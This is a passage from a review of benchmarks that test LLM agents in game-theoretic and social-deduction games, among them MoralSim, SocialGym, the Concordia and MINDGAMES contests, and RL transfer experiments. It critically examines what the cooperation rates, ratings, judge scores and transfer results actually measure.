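*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) deliberately changes what the moves mean. Its benchmark, MoralSim, puts two agents in one of three situations. In the first, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, rival AI companies can violate users' privacy to gain an advantage. In the third, rival makers of a household cleaner can sell a cheaper formula that harms the environment.

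Each situation comes as both a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the privacy dilemma, suppose two companies are competing for 88 people who want a new AI service. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 44 users. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both violate it, the scandal shrinks the market to 60, and each gets 30.

In the public goods versions, unlike those in earlier sections, the pot does not grow. If one partner pays in 93 and the other nothing, each gets 46.5 back. Contributions move money between the partners but create none, so the pair has no financial reason to contribute. The only remaining reasons are the contract, the users' privacy or the environment.

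Backmann and colleagues tested nine models on both games, with each of the three stories and a neutral version. The partner was a program that always cooperated or always defected, and half of the 32 set-ups added a risk of bankruptcy. They ran each set-up five times. The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal. The table shows how often the agents cooperated, or what share of the required amount they paid.

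| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | +43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | +48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | +21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | +28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | +26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | +12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | +17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | +14.6 |
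| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | +7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when the story had a moral side, but the size of the increase varied widely. GPT-4o and o3-mini had the same cooperation rate in the neutral version but differed by 21 points in the moral ones, so a neutral game would have been a poor guide to how either behaves when a contract is at stake. Backmann and colleagues also report that payoffs fell as cooperation rose. This follows from their payoff measure, which gives an agent 100 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates, whatever its partner does.

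All nine models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, even though contributing in the public goods game produced nothing for the pair. Part of the reason is that a public goods game allows partial contributions. Counting only full contributions lowered GPT-4o's score markedly but hardly changed those of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. Backmann and colleagues also suggest that the prisoner's dilemma makes defecting look legitimate by listing it as one of two numbered options. If so, the score depends on how the options are presented as well as on the game.

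The bankruptcy rule, under which an agent goes out of business if its earnings in any month fall below 20, lowered cooperation in every model. In the privacy and cleaner versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the rule threatens only the honest company. If its rival cheats, it gets a quarter of the customers, so it fails whenever there are fewer than 80 in total. A cheating company gets either 30 customers or three quarters of the market. The rule therefore changes the incentives as well as the story's tone, and a model that cooperates less under it may be reasoning correctly about the new risk.

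Most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy one. Breaking the contract hurts the other player, while violating privacy hurts outsiders. But the contract story is also the only one in which the players are partners rather than rivals. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari found in 2023, using models now long out of date, that the relationship between the players strongly affects cooperation. Testing a version in which the players are partners but have no contract would show how much of the effect comes from the promise.

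Average cooperation rates also describe some models better than others. A statistical model using the game, the story, the bankruptcy rule and the partner's behaviour explained 87% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's cooperation but only 26% of the variation in Llama's. Llama's average of 48.7% is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in any particular set-up.

Backmann and colleagues checked whether phrasing could explain their results by rewriting the prompts for two of the set-ups in three ways each. The rewording changed the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 1.8 points, whereas moving from the neutral version to the moral stories had changed it by 48 and 15 points. The check is small, but it suggests that these two models responded to the content of the stories rather than their phrasing.

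### Disguising a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma is discussed so widely in training data that a good result may come from memory. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents which reproduce a well-known experiment may be repeating its published findings. *CHBench* (2025) argues instead that classic games can't leak because each is a class of games, not a specific instance. Yet one of its examples has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most familiar version of the prisoner's dilemma. Its eleven randomly generated games offer better protection against leakage.

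The simplest way to disguise a game is to leave out its name. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt never mentioned a prisoner's dilemma or a crime. This is a sensible precaution, but a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs, and the experiment can't show whether recognition matters without a named version for comparison.

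Changing a game's form disguises it more than rewording it does. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turns tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are the same because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15. A model that relies on remembered board positions should do worse at the number version, but it might also do worse because it now has to add, so a drop in performance wouldn't prove that it had memorised the original.

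Bin Tareaf avoids this problem by changing the payoffs so that the famous answer is wrong. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better move in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is the textbook advice for the ordinary game, but it loses points in this version. Three of the ten models with usable results showed the same pattern.

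Another test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and the only one trained to reason, set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30, as people often do, but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points compared with rejecting.

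Memory does not explain every failure. Qwen3-8B accepted all offers under both sets of rules, even an offer of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40. Accepting 10 fits neither the human pattern nor the payoffs. A model's ability to name the game when asked also did not predict how it played, so asking whether it recognises the game is a poor substitute for changing the payoffs.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that LLMs reason about these games. In their tournaments, the models' stated rationales often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using. The models' behaviour is better evidence than these rationales. Gemini switched to defection when matches became very short, which is hard to explain as a memorised habit of cooperating. It may have drawn on game theory in its training data, but applying a known principle correctly to new conditions is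 part of reasoning. Memory becomes a problem when a model keeps giving a remembered answer after the payoffs have made it wrong.

### Which changes should affect a score

When a test is meant to measure reasoning about payoffs, a model makes an error if its choices change with details of presentation that carry no information, such as the order of the options, the layout of a description or the units of abstract points. People are sensitive to framing too, but that similarity doesn't make the score a better measure of reasoning.

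A moral story is different because it can give an agent a real reason to act. Someone who would defect in a game about points may rightly refuse to break a contract for the same gain, and a model that treated both cases alike would be ignoring part of the situation. MoralSim doesn't give agents a goal, so those that cooperated didn't disobey an instruction. If the prompt tells agents to maximise their own payoff, as it does in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, adding a contract to the story creates a conflict between obeying the prompt and being honest. The evaluator then has to decide in advance which the score should reward.

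Ye and colleagues propose a similar division, in which researchers first state their claim and then decide which changes are relevant to it. If a relevant change alters the result, the claim holds only under certain conditions. If an irrelevant change alters it, the result depends on how the researchers built the test.

A benchmark should run each game with several wordings, both option orders and at least a few payoff scales, and report the range beside the mean. Grok's rate, for example, ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the units, which a single figure would not show. Each game should also have a version in which the textbook answer loses. Moral stories need a separate score, since averaging them with neutral games would hide the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini.

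*GIFT* (2026) describes a training method that randomly transforms the payoffs of matrix games while preserving their structure, and presents the games through several prompt templates. A test could generate its variants in the same way. Cost is not much of an obstacle for small models, as the whole payoff-scaling study by Han and colleagues cost less than $160.

The range of scores a model gets when a game is reworded matters especially in a graded series, where every level has its own rules and wording. If a model scores 20 points lower on group dilemmas than on repeated games, but rewording the repeated games alone can change its score by 30 points, the drop is no evidence that the model lacks an ability that group dilemmas require.

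## SocialGym: 22 games under one tournament

A test can also have the same models play many games under one schedule, without levels, to see which results correlate. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents such a test, SocialGym, built at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version had 21 games and seven models. A revision in November 2026 added the trading card game Bohnanza and three more models, bringing the totals to 22 games, ten models and 4,588 episodes, each one complete game.

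The games fall into five families. Six are matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, and four are economic games such as bargaining and the public goods game. Four are bluffing games with hidden cards or dice, and six are hidden-role games, including Werewolf. In the last two, Survivor and Dead Last, players start with no hidden information and form alliances to vote one another out.

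No game family is supposed to require the skills of another. Even the matrix games run for five to twelve rounds, so SocialGym has no equivalent of the one-shot level in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues. Each game's rules determine the winner, so the ratings don't depend on anyone's opinion of how well a model played.

### Allowing for the opponents

The choice of opponents can matter a lot when different models interact. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network and found that the engagement an agent received depended more on its underlying model than on its assigned persona. SocialGym's schedule therefore combines the models systematically and balances seats and roles, so every model plays every side against a similar mix of opponents.

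He and colleagues then turn each episode into pairwise comparisons. In a free-for-all, a player beats every lower-scoring player that runs a different model. In a team game, they compare only players on opposing teams. They fit these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo for the chance that one player beats another. It finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once instead of updating them after every game, so the order of the games makes no difference. The average rating is 1000.

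This works only if a rating predicts results against both strong and weak opponents. He and colleagues divided each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups and compared its actual share of wins with the predicted share, counting a tie as half a win. The two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. One exception was GPT-4o, which won 38% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini, the only stronger model, rather than the predicted 42%. Refitting each model's rating separately against opponents from the top, middle and bottom of the table changed the rating by 8 points on average.

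So the overall ratings depend little on which opponents a model met. But the check pools all the competitive games, so it could miss cases where a model beats a particular rival at bluffing and loses to it at bargaining. The number of comparisons, about 3,700 per model, also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because one Werewolf game between two werewolves and four villagers can produce eight comparisons from a single result.

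### The ranking and its exceptions

The table gives the overall ratings and separate ratings for two of the families.

| Model | Overall | Hidden-role games | Matrix games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1122 | 1139 | 1123 |
| GPT-4o | 1066 | 1116 | 1020 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1019 | 1046 | 993 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1019 | 1054 | 1000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1008 | 1026 | 1029 |
| Gemma3-12B | 997 | 1038 | 890 |
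| Gemma3-4B | 955 | 904 | 1055 |
| Qwen3-4B | 953 | 917 | 994 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 934 | 902 | 919 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 922 | 858 | 976 |

GPT-5-mini's 200-point lead over Qwen3-1.7B corresponds to winning about 76% of their comparisons. But no model is best in every game, and Qwen3-1.7B, last overall, comes first in three. Gemma3-4B drops from second in the matrix games to eighth in the hidden-role games, while Gemma3-12B rises from last to fifth.

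The scoring may explain some of these reversals. Chicken is hawk-dove with two drivers, who can go straight (hawk) or swerve (dove). A model that never swerves never finishes behind its partner, and the same is true of a model that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so neither needs insight into the other player to earn a high rating. In the first version, Qwen3-32B came first in Chicken with a rating of 1328 and last in Werewolf with 817, but its moves would have to be examined to see whether never swerving was the reason.

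Some of the weaker models' losses also come from formatting, because the rules penalise a player for an unusable move. The program could use 94.9% of the models' responses as written. The share it could not use ranged from 0.6% for GPT-5-mini to 11.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these responses came in Bohnanza, and without that game the highest rate falls to 5.9%.

### Good on one side, ordinary on the other

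Resistance is a hidden-role game for five players, two of whom are spies. The players choose teams for a series of missions, and each team member secretly supports or sabotages the mission. GPT-5-mini ranks first overall in Resistance but only near the middle as a spy. Its rating is 220 points lower as a spy than as a non-spy, while Qwen2.5-3B's is 447 points higher.

Resistance is balanced when everyone plays at random, so these gaps come from the models. Other games favour one side even under random play. In Chameleon, four players know a secret word and the fifth, the Chameleon, has to bluff. Every model rates 52 to 540 points higher as the Chameleon, but random play already gives that role a 200-point advantage. The models add an average of 138 points to that advantage.

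In Undercover, four Civilians share a word and two Undercovers have a related one, such as "basketball" and "soccer". Players describe their words and vote. Compared with random play, the models do better as Civilians by an average of 282 points. Civilian ratings range from 815 to 1521 and Undercover ratings only from 781 to 995, so the models differ mainly in how well they find the Undercovers. Strong Civilians cast 90 to 98% of their first-round votes against an Undercover, compared with 40% for a Civilian voting at random among the other five players.

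Across all six hidden-role games, a model's ratings on the two sides differ by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases. A single rating for each game would hide most of this difference, as it did for Kimi and MiMo in Blood on the Clocktower.

Raw win rates are even less informative. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o's werewolves won 40% against GPT-4o villagers, and the other eight models' werewolves won between 50% and 90% against villagers played by the same model. He and colleagues offer a plausible explanation in the first version. Werewolves know their partners and remove a villager every night however well they play, while the villagers' greater numbers help only if they can work out whom to suspect and agree on a vote. Only the two strongest models did this well enough to win most games as villagers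 against werewolves played by the same model.

That success depends on conversation. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games when they could talk, but 22% in an experiment without discussion.

### Which families rank the models alike

He and colleagues ranked the models separately on each family and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings have the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

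A low correlation can simply mean that a family had too few episodes to rank the models accurately. To check this, SocialGym estimates each family's reliability. It splits the family's episodes into random halves, ranks the models on each half and correlates the two rankings, then adjusts the result for the full number of episodes.

| Family | Competitive games | Correlation with overall ranking | Reliability |
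|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 4 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If a family of games measured the same thing as the overall ranking, apart from random error, its correlation with that ranking should be close to the square root of the family's reliability. For matrix games this would be √0.89, or 0.94, but the actual correlation is 0.55. For bluffing games it would be 0.95 instead of 0.47, and for economic games 0.82 instead of 0.04. Running more episodes would therefore not make these families agree with the overall ranking.

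The overall ranking depends on the game families, and hidden-role games supply 43% of the episodes. But giving all five families equal weight produces almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. Ratings for matrix and hidden-role games have a correlation of 0.44, which is a weak basis for treating a matrix game as an easier step towards a hidden-role game.

Reliability shows whether these ten models would keep their order if they played again, but not whether another ten models would produce the same correlations. With ten models, an approximate 95% interval around a correlation of 0.55 runs from −0.1 to 0.9.

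### Reasoning and theory-of-mind tests

The hidden-role ratings also rise with scores on tests unrelated to these games. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test knowledge and reasoning, with GPQA Diamond using graduate-level science questions. ToMBench and FANToM test theory of mind. The correlations below are based on the scores He and colleagues list for each model.

| Outside test | Hidden-role games | Matrix games |
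|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| ToMBench | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| FANToM | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Scores on economic games also track the outside tests much less closely than scores on hidden-role games do. One reason may be that an agent can win Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma by sticking to a fixed rule, whereas it's harder to win Undercover without understanding what the other players have said.

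The theory-of-mind tests have the highest correlations with hidden-role play, but this doesn't establish that theory of mind matters more than general ability. The correlation for GPQA is 0.76, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.9 that includes the correlations for both theory-of-mind tests. The hidden-role ratings also fall into two clusters, six models above 1025 and four below 920, and almost any test that separates those clusters will correlate well. Within the top six, the correlation with GPQA falls to 0.43. Qwen3-32B has the second-best GPQA score of all ten models but only the sixth-best hidden-role rating.

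These models are also mostly small or old. GPT-5-mini, the strongest, is much weaker than today's leading models, and half have 12 billion parameters or fewer. The correlations could change among stronger models, which may all understand the games well and differ in other ways.

### Leaking a secret and still winning

He et al. measured secret keeping separately from winning. In Chameleon, they counted how often a model that knew the secret word avoided giving it as its clue. In Spyfall, where everyone but the spy knows the location, they counted how often the informed players avoided naming it. They also had an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' text, rate secret keeping in all six hidden-role games. The judge was Qwen3.8-27B.

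All three measures correlate more strongly with FANToM and PrivacyLens, a test of judgement about sharing private information, than with tests of general ability. But hidden-role ratings have a correlation of only about 0.32 with PrivacyLens. GPT-5-mini, the best player, ranks fifth on PrivacyLens, behind GPT-4o and all three Gemma models.

A leak does not always lose a game, which helps to explain the difference. In the first version, copies of Qwen3-32B played 30 games of Chameleon against one another. A player said the secret word outright in nine of them. The Chameleon won eight of those nine games (89%), close to its 90% win rate across all 30. The group often failed to use what it had heard. In one game with a playbook of advice, an innocent player said the secret word, "glacier". Four players, including the speaker itself, accused the speaker in exactly the same sentence.

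Copying the previous speaker was a wider problem. In the first version, about 280 of Qwen2.5-3B's turns in hidden-role games shared more than 55% of their words with the previous speaker's turn. A player who repeats the last accusation gives the group no new evidence and makes it easier for the guilty player to hide.

Another privacy test, ConfAIde, at first seemed to contradict the other results, because its correlations with the three secret-keeping measures were −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56. The test asks a model to write a reply for a character in a conversation and counts a leak if any part of the answer names the person whose secret is at stake. This penalised some models for explaining how they kept the secret. Gemma3-27B named the person outside the reply in 81% of its answers, for example to say how the reply protected that person. When He and colleagues scored only the reply, the correlations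 rose to 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19.

### A judge that knows who won

SocialGym can also be used to compare an LLM judge's scores with results fixed by rules. When He and colleagues compared players within the same episode, the judge's scores agreed with the outcome 92.5% of the time. But the judge could see the outcome, and one of its scores rated whether a player had achieved its goal. Without that score, agreement fell to 81.0%. Even the lower figure is weak evidence that the judge could recognise good play before knowing who had won.

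Other studies give reason to worry about this. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that LLM judges rated the same answer differently once they could see what other agents had said. It suggests rating the answer blind first, then reporting whether the interaction changes the rating. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), which used ultimatum games, disagreements between a judge and human annotators came mainly from outcome bias. The judge tended to accept an incoherent explanation as long as the final offer was valid.

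Xie and colleagues also use an LLM judge, to score the agents' messages and their explanations of their moves, and take the median of five runs. This reduces random variation but wouldn't remove a bias of this kind, because all five runs would share it. Comparison with people is a better check. In *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, two annotators scored 96 transcripts under the same conditions as the judges. The best judge's scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.755 for the number of lies and 0.726 for reputation. The annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.64 for lies and 0.76 for reputation, so even people found lies hard to count.

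A fluent argument can mislead human readers too. In a game of Resistance between copies of GPT-5, the players knew that one of Jacob, Melissa and Scott had sabotaged a mission. Another player argued that Jacob and Melissa should trust each other because Scott was the only suspect they had in common. The same argument works for any pair of the three, since Jacob and Scott share only Melissa as a suspect, and Melissa and Scott share only Jacob, so it gives no reason to exclude Scott. The first version of the SocialGym paper nevertheless presents it as advanced theory of mind, and a judge that rewards sophisticated reasoning about other minds might well give it a high score.

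The 92.5% agreement is therefore only limited support for judge-based benchmarks. A judge that is told the result can usually give the winner a higher score. A useful judge must also assess things the result doesn't reveal, such as whether a losing player reasoned well, and agreement with the result can't test that.

### Advice from past games

He and colleagues also tested whether models can improve by studying their own games. In the first version, GPT-5-mini played 30 games against copies of itself, read the full transcripts and wrote a playbook of general advice. The researchers added this playbook to one team's prompts, and that team played 30 games against a team without one. They repeated the cycle four times. The table gives the playbook team's average win rate in Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance. The minority side is the werewolves or spies.

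| Side with the playbook | No playbook | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 24% | 36% | 36% | 43% | 35% |
| Majority | 76% | 66% | 59% | 67% | 63% |

The first version concludes that the playbook helps the weaker side and often hurts the stronger one. Chance could produce the same pattern. The researchers chose these games partly because the minority side had done badly without a playbook, and unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

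In the revision, GPT-5-mini played against itself without a playbook 60 times in each of these three games, and the minority side won 37%, 33% and 33%, an average of 34%. If the rules and prompts stayed the same, most of the improvement was already there without the playbook. Only round three, at 43%, still looks clearly better, and it is the best of four attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the playbook with an irrelevant text of the same length.

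Lessons drawn from games can also reflect luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had eleven current models write a lesson after using one of two tools. When the more reliable tool had failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool next in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The effect was small for the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A playbook based on 30 games of Werewolf could contain similar errors, since a good plan can fail because of an unlucky vote.

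The clearest improvement came in the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows the main weakness of measuring performance by wins. Without a playbook, 74% of the five-round games between copies of Qwen3-32B ended in a tie through mutual cooperation, and each side won 13%. Qwen3-32B's first playbook advised cooperating for several rounds and defecting at the end. The player with the playbook then won 58% of games, and its opponent won none. Gemma3-27B, given the same playbook, went from no wins to winning 77% of games from one of the two seats.

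With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, five rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 15 points. A player who defects only in the last round earns 17, and the partner earns 12. A player who defects in every round against Tit for Tat also wins, by 9 points to 4. If only wins count, 17–12 and 9–4 are equally good results and both are better than 15–15, even though the player with 9 points would have earned 6 more by cooperating throughout.

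The same problem affects the four games that He and colleagues class as cooperative and leave out of the ratings, because scores in those games still depend on beating the other players. In the public goods game, the first version sorts players into a top and a bottom half by score, which favours free-riders. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) tested eight larger models in games that mix cooperation and competition, and also found that Elo-style ratings give only a partial picture. In games where both sides can gain, a benchmark should report each player's points and the group's total as well as wins.

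## New partners and new games: does the skill carry over?

An agent that plays a familiar game well may have learned a general skill in dealing with others, or only how to beat certain opponents at that game. Researchers can find out which it has learned by giving it a new game, new opponents or new teammates. Two contests and a training experiment have each tested part of this question.

### Strangers in five settings

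*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the Concordia contest, held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, which controlled things such as what the agent remembered and how it chose between actions.

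The agents acted in written scenes. They could attempt anything they could describe, and another language model, the "game master", determined what happened. In the five settings, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games with discussion in between. The organisers designed most scenes so that agents would do best for themselves by finding gains they could share with others.

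For two months, teams could test their agents once a day on public scenes. The final used 14 hidden scenes with different times, places, group sizes and background characters. In "visitor" scenes, an agent joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' characters and had to fit in with them. If they went on strike, for example, the agent would need to notice and join them. In "resident" scenes, copies of the agent were the majority and had to keep cooperating with each other, sometimes with uncooperative outsiders present. In a strike, they would need to stay out even when somebody broke it.

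The scenes in the final were new but came from the same five settings. The contest therefore tested whether agents could handle new people and details in a familiar kind of situation, which is easier than handling a new game.

Scores ran from 0 (the lowest possible result in a scene) to 1 (the highest), and the average was 0.426. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were 0.1 to 0.2 lower in settings whose labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

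Smith and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with persuasion and with enforcing norms. The scores are consistent with this, but five settings are too few to isolate an ability. Haggling is the only setting without the persuasion label, so the measured effect of persuasion is largely the difference between haggling and the other four settings. Only the pub setting has the coordination label, and it also involves hidden information and a network of friends. The model was also weak, and entrants often saw their agents say one thing and do another, which would lower the score in any setting.

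Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenes than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams had overfitted their agents to the public scenes. That is plausible, but the hidden scenes may also have been harder, and entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through. Running the final agents on both sets of scenes with the same model would have settled the question.

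The clearest evidence on new partners comes from the last round, in which the top five agents and the baseline played one another.

| Agent | Elo rating in the hidden scenes | Elo rating against the other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

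In2ai_megamind, which had ranked first, came last in the final round, behind even the baseline. It had been nearly tied with the others, leading fifth place by 26 points, which predicts winning only 54% of the time. Its exact place in the final round is uncertain, since three other ranking methods put it fourth of the six, but all the methods put taehun_cgcal first. In2ai_megamind chose a personality to counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit. The first approach may work less well against agents it wasn't built for, though one pair of agents is little evidence for that.

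### Four public games in a live arena

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a larger contest, held at NeurIPS 2025, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents that played 29,571 matches across four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide 20 troops among three battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, players can talk to each other, and each chooses separately how to treat each of the other two. In Codenames, one member of each team gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the board it refers to. The fourth game, Secret Mafia, is a version of Werewolf.

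The first three games made up the "Generalization Track". The name is misleading because the games were public and teams could train on them for months. The track tested whether one agent could play three known games and included no new ones.

Training helped small models a great deal. The team In2AI, which had also built in2ai_megamind, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the contest's games. The model finished first even in the track open to larger models, with a final score of 38.0. An entry that used GPT-5 with written instructions scored 37.1. The lead is small, and In2AI had more chances at a high score because it entered many versions of its model, seven of which placed in the top ten in Colonel Blotto.

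Good engineering also separated strong entries from weak ones. The best teams checked that every move was legal, kept private reasoning out of public messages and trained on small sets of carefully chosen games. Adding components to an agent could hurt its performance. In one team's own tests, its Secret Mafia agent won 25% of its games, but only 16.7% after the team added a memory module. The win rate rose to 45% once the team had trained the model to use the module.

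Some of what agents learned was narrow. The team RLGaming reported that its small model had learned to counter particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and tended to defect all the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who always defects can't score lower than a single partner, but can finish last among three players if the other two cooperate with each other and defect against it. With the usual payoffs, those two each earn 3 + 1 = 4 points a round, and the constant defector earns 1 + 1 = 2. RLGaming's model won 1.9% of its 257 games in the final stage.

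### Winning because others break the rules

Many games in this contest ended or changed course because an agent made an invalid move. The table shows how many games contained at least one recorded error.

| Game | First stage | Final stage | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | The program plays "cooperate" instead |
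| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Two in a row in a vote eliminate the player |

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly an artefact of counting garbled answers as cooperation. Opponents can exploit an agent that gives such an answer without persuading it of anything.

In Secret Mafia, by contrast, the top small model made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made one in 129. One low-ranked entry made errors in 111 of its 132 games, so it probably spoiled many games for everybody else. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, which left little time for deduction or deceit. The organisers therefore treat the Secret Mafia ranking mainly as a measure of how well a model survives other players' errors, and the Codenames ranking as a measure of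 both strategy and rule-following.

They consider the Colonel Blotto ranking much more reliable. That is true for the top three small models, which rarely encountered an error. But the fourth, Corleone, won 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), and 71 of those wins were forfeits by its opponent. It won only about 2 of the other 112 games. The average error rate can therefore be as low as 8.5% even when almost all of one agent's wins are forfeits.

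Rankings also depended on who was available to play. In the first stage, agents could raise their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines that were always online. The organisers stopped this in the final stage, but the pool of agents became small, and they estimate that stable ratings need more than 15 active agents per track. They have since released a fixed set of opponents with frozen ratings for testing new agents. This makes results easier to compare, but because the set is public, developers can also train against it.

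### Three games for training and three for testing

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new games directly in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, three of the six hidden-role games in SocialGym. In Insider, one player secretly knows a word that the others must find by asking yes-or-no questions, and everybody then votes on who that player was. They kept the other three games, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, out of training.

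The first step was imitation. Qwen3-4B learned to reproduce the turns that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B had taken in 292 winning games.

The second step was reinforcement learning, with winning or losing as the main reward. For each update, the model played eight games from each of 36 starting positions. It held one seat, copies of the imitation-trained model filled the rest of its team, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The training then compared the eight results from each position. If the model won six of the eight, every move in a winning game received a weight of about +0.58 and every move in a losing game about −1.73. Positive weights made moves more likely, and negative weights made them less likely. If the model won all eight games from a position, it learned nothing from them. The main run had 180 updates, or about 52,000 games.

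For the test, each model filled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, in 360 games of each kind. The table gives its share of wins.

| Model | Three training games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| with a playbook written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| after imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| after reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 29.2% | 19.7% |
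| after both steps | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.4% | 56.1% |

Qwen3-4B gained 48 points on the training games and 16 on the held-out ones. Imitation accounted for about half of the training-game gain but only 1 point of the held-out gain, so nearly all of the improvement that carried over came from reinforcement learning. The playbook of written advice helped much less, and its 4-point effect on the held-out games could easily be chance.

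### How much really carried over

The 54.4% is inflated because He and colleagues chose the main run's best version by its results on the held-out games. When they repeated the run, it reached 51.4% on those games after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below the untrained model. Ten further runs with half as many games per update ended at 45.8% on average, and the best reached 50.8%.

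A typical gain on new games is therefore closer to 7 points than 16. The same ten runs gained about 42 points on the training games, so roughly a sixth of the improvement carried over. All ten still scored higher than the imitation-trained model on the new games, so the transfer was probably not pure luck.

The opponent matters as well as the game. He and colleagues also tested the model from the main run against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against. The table shows how many points reinforcement learning added to the imitation-trained model's win rate.

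| | Against Gemma-3-27B | Against Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | +24.4 | +10.8 |
| Held-out games | +14.7 | +5.6 |

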